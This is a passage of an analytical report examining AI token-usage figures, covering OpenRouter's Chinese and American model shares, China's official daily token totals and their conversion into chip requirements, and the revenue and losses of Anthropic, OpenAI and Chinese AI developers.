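The last column gives minimums because "Others" also includes Chinese models. Between early April and late November, the top Chinese models' tokens grew more than eightfold, but their share of all tokens rose only from 48% to 53%. Most of the increase in their tokens came from OpenRouter's overall growth.

Chinese models' share among American companies has risen much further. CNBC's analysis of OpenRouter data, quoted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*, put it at 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and as much as 46% in a single week by early July 2026. Later that month Bloomberg put it at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which also cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July. CNBC's data may have ended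 before that week, or the two estimates may use different definitions of an American company.

Commentators have since applied the 60% more broadly. In August, Minevich (2026) wrote in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that Chinese models handled more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, which he put at over 20 trillion tokens a week. That volume was out of date, since OpenRouter had passed it in March and Asplund's June figure of about 250 trillion tokens a month is equivalent to 58 trillion a week.

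### Where 11 trillion tokens went

OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens in the week from 30 March to 5 April 2026. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, credits 12.96 trillion to Chinese models and 3.03 trillion to American ones, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Its figures leave about 11 trillion tokens, or 41% of the total, unattributed to either country.

The missing tokens went to models outside the top nine. These included less popular American and Chinese models and those from other countries, such as France's Mistral. The true ratio between the two countries depends on how the 11 trillion divides, as these hypothetical cases show:

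| Share of the missing tokens: US / Chinese / other | US total | Chinese total | Chinese tokens per US token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 3.0 trillion | 24.0 trillion | 7.9 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 8.5 trillion | 16.3 trillion | 1.9 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 10.7 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 1.4 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 14.0 trillion | 13.0 trillion | 0.9 |

American models would have led only if they had processed at least 90% of the missing tokens. Chinese models therefore almost certainly led that week, but perhaps by much less than 4.3 to 1. A ranking of nine models favours a country if the use of its models is concentrated in a few of them. Analysts can reduce this problem by using OpenRouter's downloadable data, which list the top 50 models each day.

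The chart of requests suggests a smaller gap between Chinese and American developers. In the week beginning 19 October, the five Chinese developers that OpenRouter named had 45.7% of requests, while OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer, probably Google, had 44.1%. (The text version of the chart leaves the third name blank.) At about the same time, seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese, with 98.7 trillion tokens, and three were American, with 22.7 trillion, again a lead of 4.3 to 1. The two comparisons differ partly because the request chart includes all of each developer's models, not just the most-used ones. Requests to Chinese models may also be longer.

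### From tokens to spending

Customers can use more Chinese tokens and still spend more on American ones:

Chinese spending ÷ US spending = (Chinese tokens ÷ US tokens) × (average Chinese price ÷ average US price)

Chinese models lead American ones 4.3 to 1 in tokens, so they bring in less money if the average American price is more than 4.3 times the Chinese one, which would make Chinese models more than about 77% cheaper. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, put the price difference between open-weight Chinese models and the top American ones at 60% to 90%, according to Quartz (2026), a range that includes the break-even point.

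List prices are a poor guide to this comparison because much of the input is cached and therefore cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated that customers in 2025 actually paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, about five times the $0.39 they paid for DeepSeek's V3. If the American models in the April week's top nine were priced like Sonnet 4 and the Chinese ones like V3, customers would have spent $5.9 million on the American models and $5.1 million on the Chinese ones.

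Even that estimate overstates Chinese revenue. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus accounted for 6.24 trillion of the 12.96 trillion Chinese tokens, and the OpenRouter leaderboard from a few days later lists both as free. The other 6.72 trillion tokens would have brought in about $2.6 million. With the free models excluded, American models would bring in more revenue than Chinese ones if their average price per token were only 2.2 times as high.

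OpenRouter's revenue gives a rough check on the whole platform. Asplund estimates annualized revenue of $140 million in July 2026. If all of it came from the 5% fee, customers were spending about $233 million a month, or $0.93 per million tokens based on June's count of 250 trillion. If Chinese models processed half of the tokens at $0.39 per million, the other half would have cost $1.47 per million and accounted for 79% of spending. Because the revenue and token figures are from different months, the calculation indicates only the likely direction of the gap.

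### Free and anonymous test models

Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter before its official release. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash processed more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week during such a test in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026). That was 20% of OpenRouter's traffic. In the week ending 22 November, it processed 12.2 trillion, or 6% of a much larger total. The model clearly found lasting users, but the test week alone would have overstated how many.

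Some test models appear under invented names. Space Bunny Alpha, from an anonymous developer, processed almost 14 trillion tokens in its first few days in September, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026). All the American models in that week's national total processed 14.2 trillion combined. Outside testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had made Space Bunny Alpha, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this, so the published totals credited it to neither China nor the United States.

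The end of a free offer may also explain why Chinese models lost their lead over American ones in April. The week of the free Qwen models was the fifth in a row in which Chinese models led. In *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), Xinhua described the week to 26 July as the thirteenth in a row, so a new run began on 27 April and Chinese models did not lead in the week before. New American models could also have caused the break.

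American companies also offer free models. Aubakirova and colleagues left Elon Musk's xAI out of one chart because it had offered its coding model free for a time. In the late October ranking, a free Nvidia model accounted for 24% of the American tokens in the top ten, and a free MiniMax model for 13% of the Chinese tokens. Removing both would have increased the Chinese lead from 4.3:1 to 5:1. Free models can badly distort the figures for a particular week, but they do not explain the overall Chinese lead.

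### Customers that OpenRouter does not see

Large companies often buy directly from the developer or through a cloud provider, where they can negotiate discounts and avoid OpenRouter's fee. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute in April 2026, or about 22 trillion a day. OpenRouter averaged less than 4 trillion a day for all companies' models in the week examined above. OpenRouter's data also omit Chinese companies' direct sales, so adding only OpenAI's would create the opposite bias, understating China's share.

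The payments company Ramp tracks what American businesses among its customers spend on tokens and subscriptions, including direct purchases that OpenRouter's data leave out. Ramp's data showed a small shift towards Chinese models in August 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Reports that American companies send 60% of their tokens to Chinese models refer only to tokens bought through OpenRouter.

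OpenRouter also attracts customers who care about price. A startup with a large AI bill can use it to send simple tasks to cheap models, while a company satisfied with one supplier has little need for a service that makes switching easy. The venture investor Tunguz describes OpenRouter's customers as developers who can compare price and performance daily. Chinese models would probably have a lower share among companies that choose a supplier once a year.

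Agents increase token counts further, because many of them reread the whole history of a task at each step. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the history ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 1.05 million in total. Under its published rules, OpenRouter counts input tokens without excluding text the model has already read. In *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, Asplund (2026) estimates that the shift from chatbots to agents has increased inference about sevenfold.

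This affects the comparison between countries because Chinese and American models may do different work. Yang quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". If so, their token totals overstate how many tasks they complete compared with American models. The smaller gap between the two countries in the chart of requests is consistent with this.

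### What developers' choices reveal

OpenRouter's data are good evidence of developers' revealed preferences (what they choose when they have alternatives), because a developer can try a rival model within minutes and switch back just as easily. Between early 2025 and July 2026, American companies moved more than half of their OpenRouter tokens from American models to Chinese ones. Lindy AI, a startup that makes AI assistants, reportedly cut its inference costs by 90% by replacing Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's, a saving that would be useful only if DeepSeek's models could do the work.

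The Chinese share is therefore strong evidence that Chinese models are good enough for many commercial tasks at their price, but much weaker evidence about which country has the best model. Developers would also move routine work to Chinese models that were a year behind but far cheaper, so a high share is about as likely whether or not China has the best model. Customers' willingness to pay several times more for an American model is better evidence of a difference in quality, although they may also be paying for reliability or legal assurances.

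Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued in Chu's article that DeepSeek's lead was especially impressive because it had raised its prices in August. However, the top-ranked model was the newer V4.1 Flash, which cost only $0.15 per million input tokens at off-peak hours. The argument would be good if customers had stayed with the same model at a much higher price.

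Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model 10% cheaper than another had only about 0.6% more use on average, and concluded that price has little effect on demand. But the models they compared differ in quality, and an expensive model may be popular because it is better. To measure the effect of price, a researcher would need to track use of the same model before and after a price change and account for new rivals.

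Customer retention may be a better sign of capability than a single week's ranking. About 40% of the customers who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the model was the first to do something those early customers needed. Many DeepSeek users left within months, but some came back, apparently after trying alternatives.

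### Where a model was made and where it runs

OpenRouter's national totals assign tokens to the country where a model's developer is based, which may not be where the model runs. Many American startups use Chinese open-weight models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The totals count these tokens as Chinese, although they are not evidence of how much computing power China has.

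OpenRouter's records identify the company that ran each request as well as the model, so it could publish totals by host. For now, an analyst using these rankings to study Chinese computing power needs separate evidence of where a model ran. Z.ai provided some for the August test of GLM-5.3-Flash when it said that Chinese-made chips had handled all the requests. If that is true, the company had enough of those chips to process more than 3 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter's customers alone.

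## National and company token totals

Chinese officials publish estimates of how many tokens AI models in China process each day. The estimates rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, and state media have since put the number above 500 trillion. Unlike OpenRouter's counts, which cover one platform, these totals are meant to cover the whole country. They are hard to interpret because the announcements don't specify which tokens are included.

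### China's official figures

Most of the figures come from the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy. At a government press conference, its head, Liu Liehong, gave the totals for early 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026, according to 环球网's *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (2026). Fujian Government (2026) adds a figure for the start of 2025. TechNode (2026) reported that the National Bureau of Statistics later repeated the March total.

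| Date | Tokens a day | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration and National Bureau of Statistics |
| June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | CCID, a state research institute |
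| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | CCTV, the state broadcaster |

The two June figures differ by a factor of almost three. CCTV's finance channel reported the higher figure on 27 August without naming the agency that produced it, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. In October another state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also gave about 500 trillion for June, according to 科学网's *信通院报告* (2026). CCID's lower figure appeared about a week later, in 浙江在线's *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). In November, speakers at a press conference for the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen still gave the March total of 140 trillion, according to 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026).

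Whether growth sped up or slowed in the second quarter of 2026 depends on which June figure is used. Daily token use grew by an average of 47% a month during 2025 and 12% a month in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then rose to 53% a month if daily use reached 500 trillion tokens in June, or slowed to 8% if it reached 175 trillion.

The annual total for 2025 is also higher than the daily figures suggest. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the official total as about 21,100 trillion tokens, an average of 58 trillion a day. Steady exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion a day would have averaged about 21 trillion, and linear growth about 50 trillion. Either use rose unusually fast early in the year, or the annual total includes tokens that the daily figures leave out.

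### What the totals include

The official total for 2025 is about 11 times as large as a market count of calls to models on public clouds, which came to 1,944 trillion. Both totals could be accurate, because the public-cloud count would normally miss requests that a company's own app sends to its own model, as well as the use of models that businesses run on private servers.

The National Data Administration released its 2025 total in a report on a national survey of data resources. The survey's rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), cite China's statistics law, which requires respondents to give true and complete information. But the announcements of the token totals don't specify whether respondents should include cached input, video, free use, employees' own use or requests from abroad. They also don't explain how the agency avoids counting a token twice when both a model's developer and its cloud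 provider report it.

Officials are still working on common standards. On 20 November 2026, Liu listed better standards for measuring and billing tokens among his agency's next steps, according to 每经网's *国家数据局* (2026). 南方网's *词元发展将有“度量衡”* (2026) reported that Guangdong, China's most populous province, had begun its first pilot for monitoring token use a month earlier.

Public explanations of the totals can also be careless. In 环球网's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展“晴雨表”*, a member of the National Data Administration's expert committee equates 140 trillion tokens with 1,000 trillion Chinese words, or about seven words per token, but the same article describes a token as a single character, word or symbol.

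Company totals have similar problems. At its 2026 I/O conference, Google said that it processed 3,200 trillion tokens a month across all its products, which Huxiu converts to 107 trillion a day. Google also said that its API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, which Huxiu converts to 27 trillion a day. The total for all products was therefore almost four times the API total.

| Company | What the figure covers | Date | Tokens a day |
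|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao models; scope unclear | Mid-2026 | 180 trillion |
| Google | All products | I/O conference, 2026 | 107 trillion |
| Google | API only | I/O conference, 2026 | 27 trillion |
| Google | API only | Second quarter of 2026 | 32 trillion |
| OpenAI | API only | April 2026 | 22 trillion |

ByteDance reports 180 trillion tokens a day, up from an earlier 120 trillion. That is six or eight times the API traffic of OpenAI or Google, but Huxiu argues that ByteDance probably uses a broad count, which would make Google's broad count of 107 trillion the fairer comparison. ByteDance's total would then be 1.7 times Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no broad count, so there is no American total to compare with China's.

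Revenue gives some support to Huxiu's reading. ByteDance's model business had annualized revenue of about $4 billion at the end of July, or roughly $0.06 per million tokens in its total. Its Doubao 2.1 Pro model costs 6 yuan, or about $0.86, per million input tokens. Cheaper models and cached input explain part of that gap, but many of the 180 trillion tokens, such as those in ByteDance's own apps, are probably free to the user.

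ByteDance's figure of 180 trillion tokens a day also casts doubt on CCID's June estimate of 175 trillion for all of China. Both can be right only if CCID's figure has a narrower scope or much of ByteDance's use is abroad.

### The jump between March and June

A broader definition could by itself explain the 3.6-fold rise from 140 trillion to 500 trillion, since Google's two counts differ by a slightly larger factor. ByteDance's figures are another reason to suspect a broader definition. If its 120 trillion and 180 trillion date from about the same months as the national totals, everyone else's use rose from 20 trillion to 320 trillion, or 16-fold, in one quarter.

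The December 2025 figures also seem to differ. CAICT described the June total as nearly four times that of December, which implies a December figure of at least 125 trillion, but the official figure for the end of the year was 100 trillion. CAICT may have recalculated the earlier months with a new method, or one of the numbers may be a loose approximation.

There is also good evidence that use grew quickly. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose about 2.6-fold between late March and June, and MiniMax told investors that it processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. Models can also now take much longer inputs. CAICT found that 95.7% of the models it monitored could handle at least 200,000 tokens at once, up more than 76 percentage points since the end of 2025.

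Real growth therefore probably accounts for a good part of the jump. It is impossible to say how much without figures for March and June that use the same definition, so analysts should avoid calculating a growth rate from 140 trillion and 500 trillion.

### Converting tokens into chips

Every token takes some computation, so a token total implies a minimum amount of computing power:

H100e running = tokens per day ÷ (24 × tokens per H100e per hour)

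The result is the number of H100-equivalents that must run continuously. A country needs more than that, because some of its chips are always idle, under repair or training new models.

Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, uses a rate of about 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour for business use. At that rate, one H100e processes 19.2 million tokens a day, so 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100e running continuously. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The June total of 500 trillion tokens a day would take 26 million H100e, more than the 20 million that Corvino cites for the whole world.

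Either the official total includes many tokens that need very little computing, or Corvino's rate for businesses, 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, is far too low. His article implies a much higher rate for casual users. He estimates that 300 million of them, each using about 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That is 300 billion tokens in 24,000 chip-hours, or 12.5 million tokens per H100e per hour, almost 16 times the business rate.

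DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure of its running costs suggests a similar rate. In one day, about 1,800 Nvidia H800s processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. An H800 counts as one H100e, so each H100e handled about 18 million tokens an hour.

| Tokens per H100e per hour | Source of the rate | H100e running for 140 trillion a day | H100e running for 500 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
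| 0.8 million | Corvino's rate for businesses | 7.3 million | 26 million |
| 12.5 million | Implied by Corvino's casual users | 0.47 million | 1.7 million |
| 18 million | DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure | 0.32 million | 1.2 million |

A claim about Z.ai's capacity also makes the lowest rate look implausible for small models. During the August test of GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips, a second platform, OpenCode, said that it had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. At the lowest rate, 0.8 million tokens per hour per H100e, that would require 5.2 million H100e, about six times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026. The capacity claim may be exaggerated, but the exaggeration would have to be very large for the lowest rate to be right.

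The conversion therefore rules out very little. Processing the March total would take between a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimated stock and more than twice that stock, depending on the rate. To narrow that range, an analyst would need to know which models produced the tokens and how much of the input came from a cache.

### Why some tokens need so little computing

Cached input could account for much of the gap, particularly if agents use many of the tokens. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, about 90% of what the model read was repeated. If 90% of China's 140 trillion tokens were cached and required no computing, the remaining 14 trillion would need 0.73 million H100e even at Corvino's lower rate. Cached tokens still use memory and some computing, however. No published figure gives their share of the national total.

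Caching explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. Of its 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion came from a cache. Excluding those, each H100e still processed about 10 million tokens an hour, more than 12 times Corvino's rate for businesses.

The computing needed per token also depends heavily on the model's size. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses on it, so a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as one that uses 30 billion. Both models' tokens count equally in a national total, which means a shift towards small models can raise the total without a matching increase in computing.

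Input also takes less chip time to process than output, because a model can read many input tokens at once but usually generates output one token after another. Some companies now run the two jobs on separate groups of chips. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) reports that Mooncake, a Chinese system of this kind, handles 75% more requests on the same hardware. By itself, a gain of that size would reduce the 7.3 million H100e only to 4.2 million.

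Images, sound and video also add many tokens. 环球网's *小词元撬动智能经济大市场* (2026) explains that a model divides each video frame into small squares and turns them into tokens. If a system used 250 tokens per second of video, a two-minute clip would be 30,000 tokens, about the same as 22,500 words of English text. Reading such a clip may take fairly little computing, but generating one takes a great deal. A large share of video could therefore make the true chip requirement higher or lower than an estimate based on the token total.

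A broad national count might also include tokens that models process on phones, in cars or on other small devices. These tokens would need no data centre chips, so including them would help to reconcile the official total with China's limited stock of chips, but would also make the total a worse guide to that stock.

H100e is an imperfect unit for inference because it compares chips by arithmetic speed, while the speed of generating text often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, notes that Nvidia's H20 has weak arithmetic but unusually fast memory, and may be better than an H100 at serving models. He estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If each H20 did as much inference as one H100, China would have the equivalent of nearly 1.3 million more H100s for inference than the H100e count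 shows.

### Checking the total against official computing figures

Chinese officials also publish a total for the country's AI computing power, in PFLOPS (a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second). A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official speech that gave 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025. *绿色算力发展研究报告* (文, 2026) gives 2.185 million for the end of June 2026, and *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (每经网, 2026) gives 2.45 million for a month later.

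An H100 performs about 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and 2 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision. The announcements don't specify which precision they use, so the June total could be 2.2 million or 1.1 million H100e. The higher figure would roughly agree with Zakaria's earlier estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China, given the chips that companies have installed since.

If China had 2.2 million H100e in June and 55% of them were serving models at any moment, each working H100e would have had to process 17 million tokens an hour to reach 500 trillion a day. That is almost exactly DeepSeek's rate in 2025. The June total is physically possible, but only if most of China's chips were serving models at about that rate. With the lower figure for computing power, they would have had to run at twice that rate.

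Growth in computing power can't explain the growth in tokens. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, the official figure for computing power rose by 37% while the reported token total rose fivefold, so tokens per unit of computing power increased 3.6-fold. Better software, more cached input and the use of chips that had been idle could all have contributed, as could a broader count of tokens or more computing power rented abroad. An analyst who assumed a fixed number of tokens per chip would have concluded that China's stock of chips had grown fivefold in six months.

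### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

Corvino tried to estimate how much computing power China needs without starting from the official token total. He listed what people and companies do with AI and estimated the chips required for each activity. Zakaria counted chips instead, and the two compared results only after both had finished.

Corvino estimates that all inference in China keeps 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest category is business use, at about 50,000 H100e. He derived the business figure from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations had each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per hour per H100e, those customers would need at least 41,000 H100e. He then added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses needed 40% as much as American ones.

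Other categories rest on even less evidence. Corvino allocates 30,000 H100e to systems that recommend videos and products, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses. He has the least confidence in the 45,000 figure.

The rest of the calculation turns running chips into installed ones:

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running inference | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
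| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% in use | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed stock | 431,000 + 128,000 | About 558,000 |
| Total stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 2,336 hours are based on the assumption that training chips work for four months a year at 80% of capacity. The 20% in the last row is Corvino's estimate of the share of all of China's chips operating at any moment. Many of the others are in transit, in new data centres that are not fully running, or in reserve.

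Zakaria also estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, although his colleague Corvino reports the estimate as 2.7 million. Zakaria's total consists of 460,000 H100e that China bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made by Chinese companies and just over 1 million accessed remotely. He is 90% confident that the true total is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

The close agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Corvino's answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. He considers 10% to 30% plausible, based on conversations and ranges others have proposed. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. That range contains nearly all of Zakaria's, so the two methods would have appeared compatible across a wide range of true values.

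The last step of Corvino's calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 H100e already include inference chips waiting for work and training chips between runs. If only 20% of all chips are operating at any moment, the total should be the number operating divided by 20%. The number operating is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, or about 271,000. The total would be 1.4 million H100e, which is half of Corvino's answer and below the bottom of Zakaria's range.

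Corvino's estimate of use is also much smaller than the official one. At 0.8 million tokens per hour each, 237,000 H100e could process 4.6 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the March total. At the 12.5 million implied by his casual users, they could process 71 trillion, or about half. His method is useful, especially because he publishes his assumptions, but his result doesn't independently confirm either Zakaria's count or the official token figures.

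### What growth in tokens means

Token use can rise simply because each task takes more tokens. One instruction to an agent can trigger several calls to a model, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). If a business replaces a chatbot that uses 2,000 tokens per task with an agent that uses 200,000, its token count rises 100-fold for the same number of tasks.

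Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Some of the extra reasoning produces better answers and some is wasted, but a token total counts both. A more capable model that reaches the answer in fewer steps would lower the total.

A popular launch can raise token counts without showing much about the model's quality. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Free access, a place in a widely used app or longer tasks could each explain part of that difference.

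Tokens become an even less reliable measure if people receive rewards for using them. A company that judges staff by token use gives them a reason to run agents on pointless work or paste in documents that the model doesn't need. Governments and lenders can create similar incentives. Beijing has issued a plan to develop its "token economy" from 2026 to 2028, and six banks have offered AI companies in one of the city's development zones nearly 2 billion yuan of credit under a "token loan" scheme, according to 东方财富网's *“炼”出智能经济度量衡* (2026). Companies will have good reason to raise their token volume if officials or lenders judge them by it.

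Chinese officials take a more favourable view. Liu says that token use is a key indicator of how much value the AI industry can create. Cai Chiyu, an engineer at the State Information Center, a government research body, calls it a barometer of the industry. He argues that businesses used to buy software once but now pay for each token they use. They have a reason to stop if the results are not worth the money, so sustained growth in paid use is evidence that AI is useful.

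Prices partly support this argument. CAICT found that the average price of tokens from Chinese models nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after adjusting for different billing methods. If customers use more of a product while its price rises, demand has usually increased. But part of the price rise may reflect a shift to larger models, and the average doesn't cover free tokens.

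MiniMax offers a more direct check because it has disclosed both revenue and token use. Its monthly tokens rose 20-fold between January and July, while its annualized revenue rose only about fivefold, from about $150 million in February to more than $800 million in August. Token growth therefore overstated MiniMax's commercial growth by a factor of roughly four.

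## Revenue and market valuations

Token totals include free and wasted use. Revenue is a more selective measure because it comes from customers who judged the output worth paying for. It also gives developers money to train their next models.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of capability than first ones, since a returning customer has already seen the results. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% for September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That means customers who were already buying a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

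### Annualized and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its service in a given period. Annualized revenue, or run rate, scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Suppose a company's sales grow by $1 million every month, from $1 million in January to $12 million in December. It recognizes $78 million for the year, but its annualized revenue in December is $144 million. It will earn that much the following year only if its monthly sales average $12 million.

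Anthropic has grown so fast that its run rate is even further above its recognized revenue. Its run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Figures in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, imply that it recognized only $35.3 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September.

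Reports of annualized revenue can also conflict. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The two reports differ by almost $20 billion for around the end of September.

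OpenAI's recognized revenue fits a September run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. The company earned $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its run rate had passed $40 billion by the end of July, or about $3.3 billion a month. A $70 billion run rate would mean $5.8 billion of revenue in September, leaving less than $1 billion for August. A $50 billion run rate would leave $2.5 billion for August, which still looks low but is much more plausible. The higher figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for.

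### Gross and net sales through cloud partners

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which keep part of what the customer pays. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report the sale in two ways:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | $0 |
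| Left for the developer | $80 | $80 |

Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies gross, while OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The choice depends on which company controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that US accounting rules permit both methods, and that Anthropic records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost.

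Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that net reporting, which excludes the cloud companies' share, would lower total revenue by 6% to 10%. These figures imply that the cloud companies keep roughly 12% to 20% of the sales they handle. Net reporting would reduce Anthropic's $81 billion run rate to between $73 billion and $76 billion, still about one and a half times OpenAI's.

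### The American and Chinese totals

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Huxiu gives similar figures, with over $40 billion for OpenAI and about $65 billion for Anthropic.

The table adds the latest American figures and those for three Chinese businesses. The Chinese run rates come from Huxiu. Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026) gives the 2025 results of Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong. OpenAI's loss comes from GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

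| Business | Annualized revenue | Recognized revenue | Loss in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion (October 2026) | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $0.6 billion, operating |
| OpenAI | $50 billion (November 2026) | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $10.9 billion, operating |
| ByteDance's AI models | $4 billion (July 2026) | No public accounts | No public accounts |
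| Zhipu | $1 billion (July 2026) | $105 million (2025) | $680 million, total |
| MiniMax | Over $0.8 billion (August 2026) | $79 million (2025) | $250 million, adjusted |

In July and August, the two American companies had about 18 times the annualized revenue of the three Chinese businesses. The comparison leaves out Google, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, among others. Anthropic and the Chinese companies were all growing quickly, Anthropic from a much larger base. Its annualized revenue rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and October, while MiniMax's rose fivefold from February to August.

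High revenue is stronger evidence that a developer's models are capable than low revenue is that they aren't. Customers rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on models that don't work, but developers of open-weight models give up much of the income their models could earn, however good they are. For example, the American company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor's customers pay Cursor rather than Moonshot. Chinese developers' low revenue therefore partly reflects their choice to release open-weight models.

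Purchases by thousands of separate customers are better evidence of usefulness than a few large contracts. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Some of the revenue may not last, since Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of it came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

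### Compute spending and losses in the listing documents

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed the company's accounts in detail to outsiders for the first time, and false statements in the filing carry legal penalties. Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
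| Compute and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

Compute costs rose by 78% while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic spent $5 billion of its third-quarter total on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A company would pay that premium only if it needed capacity sooner than its long-term suppliers could deliver it. The figures therefore support Microsoft's claim that computing power was scarce in the United States. They do not show the profit margin on serving customers, because compute costs also include the compute used to develop new models.

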